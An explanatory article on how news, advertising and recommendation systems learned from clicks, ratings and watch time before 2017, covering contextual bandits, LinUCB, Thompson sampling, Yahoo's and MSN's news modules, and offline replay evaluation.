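# Clicks, ratings and watch time: what news, advertising and recommendation systems were trained on before 2017, and whether language models followed

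## What are implicit signals, explicit ratings and contextual bandits?

A recommendation system is software that picks a few items for a person out of far more than that person could look through. News sites use these systems to fill their front pages, advertising networks to match advertisements to web pages, and video services to suggest what to watch next. In all three businesses, the software shows an item, records how the person responds, updates its estimates of what people want, and chooses again. *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (Agarwal, Bird and colleagues, 2016) divides this loop into four steps (explore, log, learn, deploy) and criticizes most existing tools for handling learning and deployment but neglecting or mishandling data collection.

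The loop needs some measure of a good response, and people respond in many ways. A reader may click on a story, finish it, give it four stars, or say in a survey a week later that it was a waste of time. These measures often conflict, so a company has to decide which ones its software will learn from.

### Three kinds of signal

An implicit signal is behaviour that a company records without asking the person anything. If someone opens a news story and stays on the page for two minutes, the click and the time spent are both implicit signals. The most common measure companies build from such behaviour is the click-through rate (CTR), the number of clicks on an item divided by the number of times the system showed it. A headline with 40 clicks in 1,000 showings has a CTR of 4%.

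A casual rating is an opinion that a user volunteers in passing, such as a thumbs-up under a video or the one-to-five-star ratings that Netflix later used in a public prediction contest, the Netflix Prize. The signal is explicit because the user means to express an opinion, but she hasn't been trained to use the scale and nobody checks her answer.

A deliberate judgment is a careful assessment of an item by someone asked to give one. Usually that person is a paid rater with written instructions, who might open a search result and grade how well it answers the query. A survey respondent who stops to consider whether a film was worth the time also counts.

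Much of the older literature draws only one line, between implicit and explicit feedback, which puts the thumbs-up and the trained rater in the same box. They have little in common beyond the fact that a person meant to give an opinion:

| | Volume | Cost | Noise | Who gives it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit signal | Very large; every visit produces some | Almost nothing per signal | High: a click may mean interest, a misleading headline or a slip of the finger | Everybody who uses the product |
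| Casual rating | Small | Little for the company, some effort for the user | Middling: people use the same scale differently | The minority who bother |
| Deliberate judgment | Smallest | High: wages, instructions, checking | Lower on the question asked, though a rater may not share the users' tastes | People the company selects |

Researchers faced the problem of volume before most companies did. GroupLens, a project that began in 1992 and brought together researchers at MIT and the University of Minnesota, tried to help readers of Usenet, a network of online discussion groups. Readers scored articles from 1 to 5, and the software predicted how much someone would like an article from the scores of people who had agreed with them in the past. Resnick, Iacovou and colleagues (1994) noted in *GroupLens* that readers had no incentive to rate anything and some incentive to wait for others to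 do it. In a pilot with four people, no participant would read even a quarter of the daily articles in a busy newsgroup about films, so they dropped that newsgroup.

*GroupLens* (Konstan, Miller and colleagues, 1997) reports a 1996 public trial in which 250 volunteers submitted 47,569 ratings in seven weeks. In the high-volume newsgroups, users still rated as few as 1% to 2% of the articles. Mostly they skipped articles that did not interest them, but they often did not rate the ones they read either, although rating took at most one extra keystroke. Informal feedback suggested that they preferred not to think about what score to give. More than half of the volunteers had stopped rating actively after a couple of weeks.

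The researchers had also timed the readers. Predictions based on reading time were nearly as accurate as predictions based on ratings, and there was far more reading-time data. The link between time and rating held whatever the length of the article. This was encouraging, though the conditions were favourable. The users had made the effort to install modified software, an article took 10 to 60 seconds to read, and nobody wrote Usenet posts to increase reading time. The researchers judged reading time by checking it against the ratings, because they wanted to know the ratings and were using reading time as an easily collected substitute.

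In *Implicit Feedback for Recommender Systems*, a short 1998 workshop paper with no experiment of its own, Oard and Kim asked whether a user's behaviour could replace explicit ratings. They sorted the useful behaviours into examination (selecting an item, dwelling on it, returning to it or buying it), retention (saving or printing it, or deleting it, which counts against it) and reference (forwarding, replying, linking or quoting). They then described two ways to use these behaviours. A system can convert them into estimated ratings, then use those estimates to predict ratings for new items. Or it can predict the behaviour itself, such as how long a person will spend on an article, and then estimate from that how much the person would value it.

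Oard and Kim knew of no full implementation of the route that predicts behaviour. The nearest was a 1993 system that predicted reading time and assumed that a longer read meant a better article, which they called a degenerate form of the inference step. A company that shows whatever has the highest predicted click-through rate does much the same thing, because it predicts behaviour but skips the step of judging what that behaviour is worth.

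### Four uses of a signal

A signal such as a rating can enter the loop at four different places, so knowing that a company collects ratings tells us very little about how it uses them. An invented video service can serve as an example.

Its model's inputs include each viewer's past thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The engineers train the model to predict how many minutes the viewer will watch, so minutes are the training target. Before showing a new version to any viewer, they test it on stored data. As an offline metric, they check whether its top suggestions agree with the grades that paid raters gave to 5,000 sample videos. Finally, they give the new version to a random slice of viewers and ship it only if more of those viewers come back within a week, which makes return visits the launch metric.

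This service uses casual ratings, deliberate judgments and two sorts of behaviour. The thumbs affect its suggestions only so far as they help to predict minutes watched, though its managers could truthfully tell the press that it takes viewers' ratings into account. If viewers reliably thumb down a kind of video that they then watch to the end, the model will learn to suggest more of it.

The paid raters' grades also have less influence than they appear to. If they disagree with return visits and the company usually trusts the live result, the grades can delay a launch or start an argument, but little else. The launch metric can also change the product gradually. Suppose that each year the engineers build twenty models, all with minutes as the target, and ship the three that raise return visits. After several years the product will have moved a long way towards whatever brings people back,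 though no model was ever trained on return visits. Finding out what a system optimises therefore requires asking about both the target and the launch metric, since a list of inputs is weak evidence.

### Partial feedback

Behavioural logs record how visitors responded to what a site showed them, but not how they would have responded to something else, and more traffic does not fill this gap. If a visitor ignores an advertisement for shoes, the log does not show whether she would have clicked on one for train tickets. *The Offset Tree for Learning with Partial Labels* (2008) uses the example of an advertisement that was not displayed to distinguish such problems from ordinary supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples with known answers. If a photograph is labelled "dog", the label can be used to score every answer the program might have given. Researchers call this full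 feedback, and they call the advertiser's situation partial or bandit feedback because a click can be used to score only the advertisement that was shown.

The word "bandit" comes from the slot machine, the one-armed bandit. A gambler in front of a row of machines finds out only what the machine he plays pays. Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, dates the study of this problem to a paper by Thompson in 1933. The contextual bandit adds some information before each pull. Langford and Zhang, in *The Epoch-Greedy Algorithm for Contextual Multi-armed Bandits*, gave a clean definition in 2007, with web advertising as their motive. On every round, chance draws a context $x$ and a reward for each of $k$ possible actions:

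$$(x, r_1, \dots, r_k) \sim P$$

The player observes $x$, chooses one action $a$, and learns only that action's reward, $r_a$. For an advertising network, $x$ is the web page (and perhaps the visitor's profile), the actions are the advertisements, and the reward is the revenue from a click. A policy is a rule that chooses an action for each context. Langford and Zhang measure an algorithm by its regret, which is the reward that the best policy in some set would have earned over all the rounds, minus the reward the algorithm earned.

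*Contextual Bandit Algorithms with Supervised Learning Guarantees* (2010) measures a learner's regret, the reward it loses compared with the best of $N$ policies over $T$ rounds. If the learner sees the rewards of all $K$ actions in each round, standard methods keep regret to the order of $\sqrt{T \ln N}$. If it sees only the reward of the action it took, the paper's new algorithm keeps regret to the order of $\sqrt{TK \ln N}$. Dividing both by $T$ gives the average regret per round, so the learner with partial feedback needs $K$ times as many rounds to do equally well. With ten candidate stories, that means about ten times as many visits, which a large website has.

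The guarantee holds only for a learner that tries different actions, and it covers only the immediate reward. Langford and Zhang treat each page visit as a random draw from a distribution that the system does not control, so what it shows now doesn't affect who arrives next or their mood. This is a fair approximation for a front page over one afternoon but a poor one over a year, since readers who tire of misleading headlines may stop coming, and no click records their absence. Full reinforcement learning drops this assumption and lets an action change the next situation, and through it all later rewards. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) points out that practitioners often classify contextual bandits as reinforcement learning because they too have actions, rewards and a policy, but that the bandit setting ignores the system's effect on its own environment. Changes that the system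 caused can therefore look as if they came from outside.

Another way round the gap is to ask people. Resnick and colleagues wanted to compare rival prediction methods, but realised that ordinary ratings were unsuitable because readers had rated only the articles that one method steered them to. Under a different method, they might have read and liked others. So the researchers asked the volunteers in their next test to read and rate every article in a fixed set. This is the closest the early GroupLens work came to deliberate judgment. Such judgments have an advantage regardless of how carefully people think, because whoever asks for them can choose the items.

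A system can also ask people to choose between two items. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) describes this as "dueling" feedback, in which the learner finds out which item a person prefers but gets no score for either. Its example is asking whether you would like fish or chicken. Paid raters give this kind of feedback when they compare two answers from a language model.

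### Exploration, exploitation and the A/B test

Suppose a news site has shown story A 1,000 times, for 50 clicks, and story B 20 times, for none. A system that always picks the story with the best record will never show B again. But if B's true CTR is 8%, compared with A's 5%, B will still get no clicks in 20 showings about one time in five. The system cannot discover its mistake because it has stopped collecting data on B. Agarwal and colleagues found this problem in practice. The systems that their software replaced did not explore, so they could not evaluate the actions they never picked.

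A system explores when it chooses an item in order to learn about it, and exploits when it chooses the item that looks best now. The simplest compromise is epsilon-greedy, in which the system picks at random with a small probability, say 10%, and otherwise picks the current favourite. With ten stories and 100,000 visits a day, each story gets at least about 1,000 showings, enough to tell an 8% click rate from a 5% one. More sophisticated methods, such as the LinUCB algorithm that Yahoo's researchers tried on news, focus exploration on items whose appeal is still uncertain.

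Langford and Zhang's analysis shows how much exploration is worth paying for. Suppose a site will have $T$ visits, spends the first $n$ of them on random choices, and then follows the best policy it has found, which falls short of the true best by $\varepsilon_n$ per visit. If we count every random choice as a total loss, the regret is at most

$$n + (T - n)\,\varepsilon_n$$

The first term grows with exploration and the other shrinks, because more random data gives a better policy. Suppose $\varepsilon_n = 1/\sqrt{n}$ and the site gets a million visits. Exploring for 100 visits gives a regret of about 100,000, and exploring for 100,000 gives about 103,000. The best choice is near 6,300 visits, under 1% of the traffic, where the regret is about 19,000. A site seldom knows $T$ in advance, so their Epoch-Greedy algorithm repeatedly makes one random choice and then a run of choices using its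 current best policy, with longer runs as the policy improves. Its regret is at most three times the bound for a site that knew $T$.

Random choice corrects only the bias that comes from the system's own selection. Rewards also arrive at different speeds, and Agarwal and colleagues warn that fast clicks on clickbait can tilt a system towards it until slower evidence about other stories comes in. They therefore held back all data for the same fixed delay before the learner could use it. This evens out the timing, but a click on clickbait still counts as much as any other click.

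An A/B test also randomises, but over people or traffic, and it compares whole policies. The company sends one random share of users to the current system and another to the new one over the same days, then compares the launch metric. Breaking news or a holiday affects both groups alike, so a difference too large to be luck must come from the change. Because the new policy actually runs, the test can also detect some of what a bandit leaves out, such as users coming back less often, provided that it lasts long enough and somebody measures this. However, each policy needs its own share of live traffic, so the data a company must collect grows in proportion to the number of policies it wants to try, and some users get the bad ones while the test runs.

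## How did Yahoo learn which news story to show?

In the late 2000s, the most prominent panel on Yahoo's front page was the Today Module. It showed four stories as small pictures with titles. One of them, by default the first, also appeared in a larger space with a big picture, a short summary and related links. The first slot drew far more clicks than the others, so Yahoo cared most about which story to put there. The page received several hundred million visits a day, and the servers had a few milliseconds to choose a story for each.

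For many years editors placed the stories by hand, and all visitors saw the same four at any given moment. *Online Models for Content Optimization*, by Deepak Agarwal, Chen and colleagues, describes the system that had taken over the placing by about 2008. Editors still kept a pool of 16 live stories, adding a few new ones every few hours and removing those that had faded, and the software chose which stories to show from that pool.

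### Why older methods fitted badly

The GroupLens method of predicting from like-minded readers is called collaborative filtering. Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, explain that it works well when users' histories overlap a good deal and the catalogue hardly changes. A film library comes close to meeting those conditions, but the Today Module did not. Its stories lasted six to eight hours, so a story was nearly due for removal by the time enough people with known tastes had read it. Many visitors were also new to the site and had no history to compare. Content-based filtering, which matches a story's subject to what someone has read before, can handle a new story but not a new visitor, and it keeps offering people similar stories.

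Yahoo's engineers also tried to predict clicks from descriptions of the visitors and stories. They recorded each visitor's age, gender, location and inferred interests, and each story's category, web address and headline keywords, then trained models on logs from the period when editors placed the stories. These models did poorly. Two sports stories with the same description could have very different click-through rates, and a single story's rate changed dramatically within hours. The clicks in the logs also depended on both a story's appeal and the editors' decisions about when and where to show it. The engineers concluded that they had to track each story's clicks as they came in.

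### The system Yahoo deployed

The deployed system sent a small random share of visits to a "random bucket", where it showed the stories in rotation. Each story got 300 to 400 showings in the first slot of this bucket every five minutes. The software then updated its estimate of each story's click-through rate, and a story from the random bucket replaced the one shown to other visitors if its estimated rate was higher.

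The simplest of the three models that Yahoo tried ignored who the visitor was. In each five-minute interval $t$ it took a story's clicks $c_t$ and showings $n_t$ and computed

$$y_t = \log(c_t + 0.5) - \log(n_t - c_t + 0.5)$$

The model converted the clicks in each interval into the logarithm of the odds of a click, adding one half to the counts of clicks and non-clicks so that an interval without clicks still gave a number. It then adjusted for the time of day, fitted a line through these values, and let the line's height and slope change over time. The line needed a slope because a story's click-through rate falls as the same visitors see it repeatedly.

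For a month, Agarwal and colleagues at Yahoo tested the three models against the editors' placement on random groups of users. All three models raised the click-through rate by 30% to 60% over the editors, mainly because more people clicked, rather than because the same people clicked more often. To the team's surprise, the two models that used visitors' characteristics did no better than the one that showed everybody the most popular story.

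They traced this to the editors, who picked stories they expected everyone to like, which left little to gain from personalisation. Some stories did have a particular audience, with a click-through rate in one group at least double the story's overall rate. But the pool almost always held another story that was even more popular with that group. When the team divided visitors by age and gender, the best possible personalisation would have added only about 1% to the click-through rate.

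The live test is good evidence that software placed stories better than editors, as measured by clicks. Editors also maintained what the Yahoo team called the "voice" of the site, the mix of stories that readers had come to expect, which the test did not measure. The software's selections kept that voice because editors had already approved every story in the pool.

Yahoo later published larger figures. Agarwal (2011), in a lecture at Rutgers University, quoted the company's chief executive, Carol Bartz, as saying in late 2009 that click-through rates in the module had more than doubled. Battelle Media's *Yahoo Visualizes Its Content Core* (2012) reproduced a press release that claimed a 300% rise for the home page. The month-long test is better evidence of the algorithm's effect, because these later figures compare one period with another and so include the effects of anything else that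 changed in between.

### News as a contextual bandit

Li and colleagues, of Yahoo Labs and Princeton, treated the choice of story as a contextual bandit. On visit $t$, the algorithm picks one story, $a_t$, to show from the current set $\mathcal{A}_t$. The stories are called arms, after the arm of a slot machine. For each story $a$, the algorithm has a list of numbers $\mathbf{x}_{t,a}$, called the context, that describes the visitor and the story. The payoff is 1 if the visitor clicks and 0 if not.

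With this payoff, a story's expected payoff is its click-through rate for that visitor, so the algorithm that collects the most payoff collects the most clicks. Write $\mu_t(a)$ for the click-through rate of story $a$ with the visitor on visit $t$. The algorithm's regret over $T$ visits is

$$R(T) = \mathbf{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \big(\mu_t(a_t^*) - \mu_t(a_t)\big)\right]$$

where $a_t^*$ is the story with the highest $\mu_t$. Langford and Zhang had compared a learner with the best policy in some set, while this definition compares it with the best story on every visit. The set $\mathcal{A}_t$ carries a $t$ because editors keep changing the pool.

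### LinUCB step by step

When epsilon-greedy picks a story at random, it is as likely to pick one that readers have already ignored 5,000 times as one that arrived a minute ago. Upper confidence bound (UCB) methods instead estimate each story's click-through rate, add a margin that is wide when there is little data, and show the story with the highest total. A new story gets shown because its margin is wide. As data accumulate, the margin shrinks, and the story keeps being shown only if enough readers click on it.

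Computing the margin is expensive in general once visitors differ from one another. LinUCB, the algorithm that Li and colleagues proposed, makes it cheap by assuming that a story's click probability is a weighted sum of the features:

$$\mathbf{E}[r_{t,a} \mid \mathbf{x}_{t,a}] = \mathbf{x}_{t,a}^{\top}\boldsymbol{\theta}_a$$

Here $\boldsymbol{\theta}_a$ is a list of $d$ unknown weights, one for each feature. In the "disjoint" version, each story has its own weights, which are estimated only from the times that story was shown. For each story, the algorithm stores a $d \times d$ matrix $\mathbf{A}_a$, which records what kinds of visitor have seen the story, and a list $\mathbf{b}_a$, which records what kinds have clicked. On each visit, the algorithm does the following.

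1. If a story is new, it sets $\mathbf{A}_a$ to the identity matrix and $\mathbf{b}_a$ to zeros.
2. It estimates each story's weights as $\hat{\boldsymbol{\theta}}_a = \mathbf{A}_a^{-1}\mathbf{b}_a$. Statisticians call this ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty that holds the weights near zero until the data outweigh it.
3. It takes the features $\mathbf{x}$ of the current visit and computes $s_a = \sqrt{\mathbf{x}^{\top}\mathbf{A}_a^{-1}\mathbf{x}}$, which is large when few such visitors have seen the story. The story's score is its estimated click-through rate, $\mathbf{x}^{\top}\hat{\boldsymbol{\theta}}_a$, plus the margin $\alpha s_a$.
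4. It shows the story with the highest score and breaks ties at random.
5. It observes the payoff $r_t$, adds $\mathbf{x}_{t,a_t}\mathbf{x}_{t,a_t}^{\top}$ to the shown story's matrix and $r_t\mathbf{x}_{t,a_t}$ to its list, and leaves the other stories alone.

The square root in the third step depends on the visitor as well as the story. Suppose there are only two features, one marking sports readers and one marking finance readers, and a story has been shown to 100 sports readers and no finance readers. The square root is then about 0.1 for the next sports reader and 1 for the next finance reader, so LinUCB treats the story as well understood for sports readers and unknown for finance readers.

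$\alpha$ sets how much the margin counts. If the linear assumption holds and the clicks are independent given the features, the true click-through rate lies within the margin of the estimate with probability at least $1-\delta$ when $\alpha = 1 + \sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/2}$, which is about 2.4 for 95% confidence. Li and colleagues noted that this value may be too cautious in practice, and they picked $\alpha$ by trying several values on a day of data. They also sketched a proof that regret grows only on the order of $\sqrt{KdT}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, but the proof requires a fixed set of $K$ stories. Yahoo's pool kept changing, so the theory makes LinUCB reasonable to try on news but doesn't guarantee how well it will do.

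### A worked example

With a single feature that always equals 1, LinUCB ignores differences between visitors and the matrices shrink to ordinary numbers. A story with $n$ showings and $c$ clicks has $\mathbf{A} = n + 1$ and $\mathbf{b} = c$, so its score is

$$\frac{c}{n+1} + \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{n+1}}$$

Suppose story A has had 100 showings and 5 clicks, and story B has had 10 showings and no clicks.

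| | Estimate | Margin before $\alpha$ | Score at $\alpha = 0.2$ | Score at $\alpha = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story A | 0.050 | 0.100 | 0.069 | 0.099 |
| Story B | 0 | 0.302 | 0.060 | 0.151 |

The algorithm shows A when the setting is 0.2 and B when it is 0.5, with the switch near 0.245. At a lower setting, B's ten failures are enough for the algorithm to go on with A, while at a higher one it shows B again to learn more about it.

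With $\alpha$ at 0.5, the algorithm shows B 15 more times if nobody clicks. By then B's score has dropped to 0.098, just under A's, so the algorithm goes back to A. If the next visitor clicks on B instead, its score jumps to 0.228. LinUCB therefore finds good stories quickly while losing few clicks on bad ones.

### Sharing what the clicks teach

The disjoint version wastes information. If a group of readers has clicked on four football stories, the algorithm starts from nothing when a fifth arrives. The "hybrid" version adds a second set of weights, $\boldsymbol{\beta}$, which all stories share:

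$$\Pr(\text{click}) = \boldsymbol{\theta}_a^{\top}\mathbf{x} + \boldsymbol{\beta}^{\top}\mathbf{z}$$

The features $\mathbf{z}$ describe the combination of visitor and story, such as a reader from the sports-loving group being shown a sports story. On each visit the algorithm first estimates the shared weights from every story's showings, then fits each story's own weights to what the shared weights don't explain. The margin is more complicated because an error in the shared weights affects every story's score. But all the matrices stay the same size as clicks accumulate, so the algorithm remains fast enough for a busy page.

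### The test on May 2009 traffic

Li and colleagues compared the algorithms on visits from May 2009 for which Yahoo had picked the story at random from the editors' pool. They used about 4.7 million events from 1 May to tune each algorithm's single parameter, and a week of events from 3 to 9 May to score the algorithms. That week had over 33 million events according to the paper's abstract and about 36 million according to its data section. The researchers replayed the log instead of running the algorithms on the live page, and counted only the visits where an algorithm picked the story that the visitor had seen.

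Yahoo held over a thousand facts about each visitor, mostly categories of past behaviour on its sites, along with gender, age band and location. To compress them, it used clicks from September 2008 to model which kinds of visitor click on which kinds of story, then sorted visitors into five clusters with similar tastes. Six numbers then described each visitor, five for how strongly the visitor belonged to each cluster and one constant. Yahoo reduced each story to six numbers in the same way. Multiplying each visitor number by each story number gave the 36 shared features of the hybrid version. Clicks were both the training target and the offline metric, and past behaviour supplied most of the input.

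The paper reports each click-through rate as a multiple of the rate from choosing stories at random, to keep business figures secret. It also separates a "learning" bucket, where an algorithm explores, from a "deployment" bucket, which shows whichever story currently has the highest estimated click-through rate. The deployment bucket matters more because most visitors would be in it. The last column shows the results when the algorithms could learn from only 1% of the data, which imitates a far larger pool of stories with the same traffic.

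| Method | Uses visitor features | Deployment, all data | Deployment, 1% of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-greedy | No | 1.596 | 1.234 |
| UCB | No | 1.594 | 1.354 |
| Epsilon-greedy, run separately in five segments | Yes | 1.742 | 1.245 |
| UCB, run separately in five segments | Yes | 1.781 | 1.398 |
| LinUCB, disjoint | Yes | 1.795 | 1.382 |
| LinUCB, hybrid | Yes | 1.730 | 1.482 |

Disjoint LinUCB got 12.5% more clicks than epsilon-greedy. Most of the improvement over random choice needed no personalisation, since finding the popular stories raised clicks by about 60%. Li and colleagues also calculated the result of showing everyone the story that was most popular in hindsight. That rule got 1.615 times as many clicks as random choice, so epsilon-greedy could hardly have improved without using information about the visitor. LinUCB beat the hindsight rule by 11%, and that gain had to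 come from showing different people different stories.

A much simpler method, which assigned each visitor to one of the five clusters and ran an ordinary UCB algorithm in each, scored 1.781, less than 1% below LinUCB. Li and colleagues thought the results were close because, for about 85% of users, one cluster had a weight above one half, so LinUCB's more detailed description of them was close to simple cluster membership. Learning the clusters from clicks mattered much more than the choice of algorithm used with them.

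The choice of algorithm mattered more when data were scarce. With 1% of the data, the hybrid version beat epsilon-greedy by 20.1% and the disjoint version by about 7%, because it could use a click on one story to learn about others. With all the data, the hybrid version did worse than the disjoint one. Aimed exploration also lost fewer clicks during learning. With all the data, disjoint LinUCB got 24% more clicks than epsilon-greedy in the learning bucket.

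Each of these numbers comes from a single run. The researchers argued that this was enough given the size of the data, but the table gives some reason to doubt small differences. In the learning bucket, epsilon-greedy with five segments scored higher with 10% of the data (1.284) than with 20% (1.119), and there is no good reason why halving the data should help. Differences of 10% or 20% that recur at every data size are probably real, but the 0.8% difference between LinUCB and the segmented UCB could easily be noise.

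The gain from personalisation that Li and colleagues estimated offline also conflicts with the earlier live test, where personalisation added nothing. They grouped visitors by what they had clicked on, which is likely to separate tastes better than age and gender do, but the earlier team had also tried behavioural features live without a significant gain. The pool of stories may have grown more varied between the two studies, or the offline estimate may overstate the benefit of personalisation. The live result deserves more weight, so although Yahoo's bandits clearly beat manual placement on clicks, it is less clear that knowing the visitor helped much.

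### Thompson sampling and late clicks

Clicks on Yahoo's front page reached the learning system late, roughly two to ten minutes after the view, and the models updated in batches. LinUCB's scores determine its choice, so between updates it shows the same story to every similar visitor. If that story is a bad one, the mistake lasts until the next update.

In their 2011 Yahoo Research paper *An Empirical Evaluation of Thompson Sampling*, Chapelle and Li tested a method Thompson proposed in 1933. Thompson sampling shows each story with a probability equal to its chance of being the best one, given the evidence so far. The algorithm does this without calculating that probability. It keeps a range of plausible click-through rates for each story, draws one value at random from each range, and shows the story with the highest draw.

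In the simplest case, without features, the plausible click rates for a story with $S$ clicks and $F$ showings without a click follow a Beta distribution with parameters $S+1$ and $F+1$. For stories A and B from the worked example, the draw for B is higher about 53% of the time, so the algorithm splits its showings almost evenly between them. After 15 more showings of B without a click, B's share falls to about 25%. LinUCB with $\alpha$ at 0.5 would have given B every one of those showings and then immediately stopped showing it. For news, where visitors differ, Chapelle and Li used a model that predicts clicks from 21 visitor features. On each visit, they drew a random set of plausible weights for the model and showed the story with the highest predicted click rate.

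They measured the effect of delay in a simulation with ten items, in which new items occasionally replaced old ones. When feedback came after every step, UCB's regret over a million steps was 24,145 and Thompson sampling's was 9,105. When feedback came only every 1,000 steps, regret rose more for UCB, to 226,220, than for Thompson sampling, to 59,256.

They then replayed over 34 million random front-page events from June 2009, updating the algorithms 10, 30 or 60 minutes late. UCB did well at the short delay but got worse as the delay grew, while the randomised methods declined less. At one hour, Thompson sampling did significantly better than the rest.

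A third test, on display advertising, is harder to interpret because the clicks were simulated. The pages and advertisements were real, but there were often hundreds of eligible advertisements, so the replay method would have thrown away nearly all the data. Thompson sampling lost 3.72% of the achievable clicks at its best setting, and LinUCB lost 4.14%. A rule that never explored, and always showed the advertisement with the highest estimated click rate, lost 5.00%. Random choice lost 31.95%. Exploration helped, but the rule without it achieved most of the improvement over random choice. Chapelle and Li suggested that the constant change of visitors and pages produces some exploration by accident.

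### The Microsoft service on MSN

The Yahoo algorithms were built for one page. Microsoft researchers tried to turn the same idea into a general product, the Decision Service, whose largest customer was the MSN home page. Agarwal and colleagues at Microsoft describe a set-up much like Yahoo's. Editors selected and ranked the current stories, usually a few tens of them. The context was the visitor's location and, for logged-in visitors, details such as age and the topics of stories they had clicked on before. The reward was a click on the story in the most prominent slot, and the service used the resulting policy to fill the other slots too.

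MSN explored using plain epsilon-greedy with $\epsilon$ at 33%, so a third of its decisions were random. This was probably workable because editors had already approved every candidate. The same amount of random choice from an open collection of web pages would give visitors a terrible experience.

MSN's previous attempts to use machine learning had done worse than the editors' ordering. Yahoo's first models, which learned from logs without random choices, had also failed. In a two-week A/B test against the editors' ordering, the Decision Service raised the click-through rate by more than 25% in a segment of the page called the Slate, and by 5.3% in the Panel, which had ten times the traffic. MSN made the service the default for logged-in users in early 2016, when it was handling thousands of requests per second.

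The editors could also cause errors in the log by locking a breaking story into a slot, which overrode the software's choice. The log was wrong if it paired the story the visitor saw with the probability the software had given to another story. When the researchers imitated this mistake by overriding 10% of the choices in a day's data, the system's estimate of its own performance came out three times too high. They solved the problem by having the software record each choice as it made it.

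Policies for choosing news also went out of date quickly. A policy trained on one day of MSN data and not updated got 73% of the click-through rate of a freshly trained one the next day, and 46% the day after. MSN therefore loaded a new model every five minutes.

### What a payoff of one per click ignores

When every click has a payoff of one, the system cannot distinguish a story that a reader finishes from one that she closes at once in annoyance. Suppose 5% of visitors click one headline and stay 20 seconds on average, while 4% click another and stay 90 seconds. The first headline yields an average of 1 second of reading per showing and the second yields 3.6, but a bandit that counts clicks will learn to show the first.

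People who built these systems said that optimising for clicks alone was not enough. The abstract of *Click shaping to optimize multiple objectives* (2011) calls a click "only the starting point of a user's journey" and proposes to optimise clicks together with the time and revenue that follow. *Multiobjective Optimization* (2016), a book chapter by Agarwal and Chen, two of the engineers behind Yahoo's system, makes the same complaint about recommendation methods in general. Yahoo later added reading time.

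LinUCB can use any number as its payoff, not only clicks. Another customer of the Decision Service, the advertising company TrackRevenue, used revenue. Clicks had the advantage of arriving within minutes. A Today Module story lasted six to eight hours, so a survey answer the next day, or a return visit the following week, would come too late to help choose that story.

A slow signal can still help to choose between policies, since a policy lasts longer than a story. MSN used sessions per user and average session length in this way, and both held steady or improved during its test. Agarwal and colleagues at Microsoft concluded that click-through rate agreed with longer-term goals in this case. This is useful evidence against the worry that the extra clicks came from tricking people, but the experiment lasted two weeks, used stories that editors had vetted, and measured how much people used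 the site rather than what they thought of it.

Yahoo's random data from May 2009 can show which story got a click on a given view, but not whether a week of such stories made anyone come back more often. Li and colleagues chose visits at random rather than people, so a visitor who refreshed her browser might get the ordinary page the second time.

A payoff of zero, meaning no click, is also ambiguous. A visitor who learned what she wanted from the headline and summary counts as a failure, and so does one who came to check the weather or her mail and never looked at the panel. Visitors who never looked do less harm to the ranking if they are spread evenly over the stories, but a headline that tells the whole story tends to get fewer clicks than one that holds something back.

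Finally, clicks do not measure whether a story is important, so Yahoo left that judgment to its editors. CMSWire's *Yahoo Knows What You Want Adapting Today Algorithm to Rest of Site* reported that editors could override the software and display stories they thought important, whatever clicks it predicted. Editors also chose the pool of stories that could appear. Their judgment therefore had a stronger role than any of the four uses of a signal in the previous section, because no number of clicks could put a story on the page if they had left it out of the pool.

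However, the editors also saw the click data. According to the same CMSWire article, Yahoo's analytics helped them understand which stories were likely to appeal to readers. A 2016 *New York Times* report, excerpted by Nieman Lab (2016), described how the editors of Yahoo's own magazines fought the home page editors for prominent display. The home page editors relied on reader data and algorithms, and preferred articles licensed from other sites because those drew more traffic.

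## How can a new selection rule be judged from old logs?

An A/B test shows whether a new algorithm chooses better stories, but only after engineers have built it into the live page. Testing the algorithm on Yahoo's records of many millions of past visits would have taken much less work, but because of partial feedback, those records contain no outcomes for stories the old policy did not show.

A common workaround was to build a simulator, a model of how visitors click, and run the new algorithm against it. Li, Chu and colleagues (2011), in *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms*, objected that good simulators are hard to build and that any error in the model carries over into the result. They proposed a method using only recorded clicks, provided that the logged stories were chosen at random.

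### Replay

In a replay test, engineers take the logged visits in order and show each one to the new algorithm without the outcome. If the algorithm picks the story that the visitor saw, they keep the visit, record whether the visitor clicked, and let the algorithm learn from the result. If it picks any other story, they discard the visit and leave the algorithm unchanged.

Suppose the log's policy picked among $K$ stories with equal probability. Whatever the new algorithm chooses on a given visit, the log's choice matches it with probability $1/K$, regardless of who the visitor is or what she would have clicked. The kept visits are therefore a fair sample of all visits, and in each of them the visitor saw what the new algorithm would have shown her. Because the algorithm learns only from kept visits, any given sequence of visits, choices and clicks is also as likely as it would be on the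 live page. This makes the estimate unbiased, meaning that it is right on average over many possible logs.

To keep $T$ visits, the engineers need $KT$ logged visits on average, where $K$ is the number of stories to choose from. With 20 stories, a log of 40 million visits shrinks to about 2 million. For a policy that doesn't learn as it goes, with a true click-through rate of $g$, the error after $L$ logged visits is on the order of $\sqrt{Kg/L}$. At a 4% click-through rate and 40 million logged visits, the error is roughly 0.014 percentage points, ignoring constant factors.

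Estimates from old logs can be less reliable for algorithms that learn. Li and colleagues give the example of an algorithm that shows either the winning story forever or the losing one, depending on a coin flip in the first visitor's data. Its average payoff is one half, but any single run gives zero or one, however long the log. Estimates for ordinary learning algorithms varied much less. Over 100 runs on random halves of a log of some 4 million visits, the standard deviation of the estimated click-through rate was about 2.4% of its mean for epsilon-greedy and below 1.5% for UCB and LinUCB.

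### Did replay match the live page?

The mathematics relies on the assumptions that visits are independent and that the set of stories never changes. Neither was true of Yahoo's front page, so the researchers compared replayed results with live ones. For ten days in November 2009, they served one group of visitors the story with the highest estimated click-through rate and another group random stories from a pool of about 20. They then replayed the first group's policy on the second group's 40 million visits. The replayed click-through rates were very close to the live ones, for each day and for each story with more than 20,000 live views.

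The researchers first had to correct for repeat visits. Visitors in the live group saw the same winning story each time they came back, which lowered its click-through rate, while visitors in the random group usually saw a different one. The researchers therefore counted consecutive views of one story by the same person as a single view.

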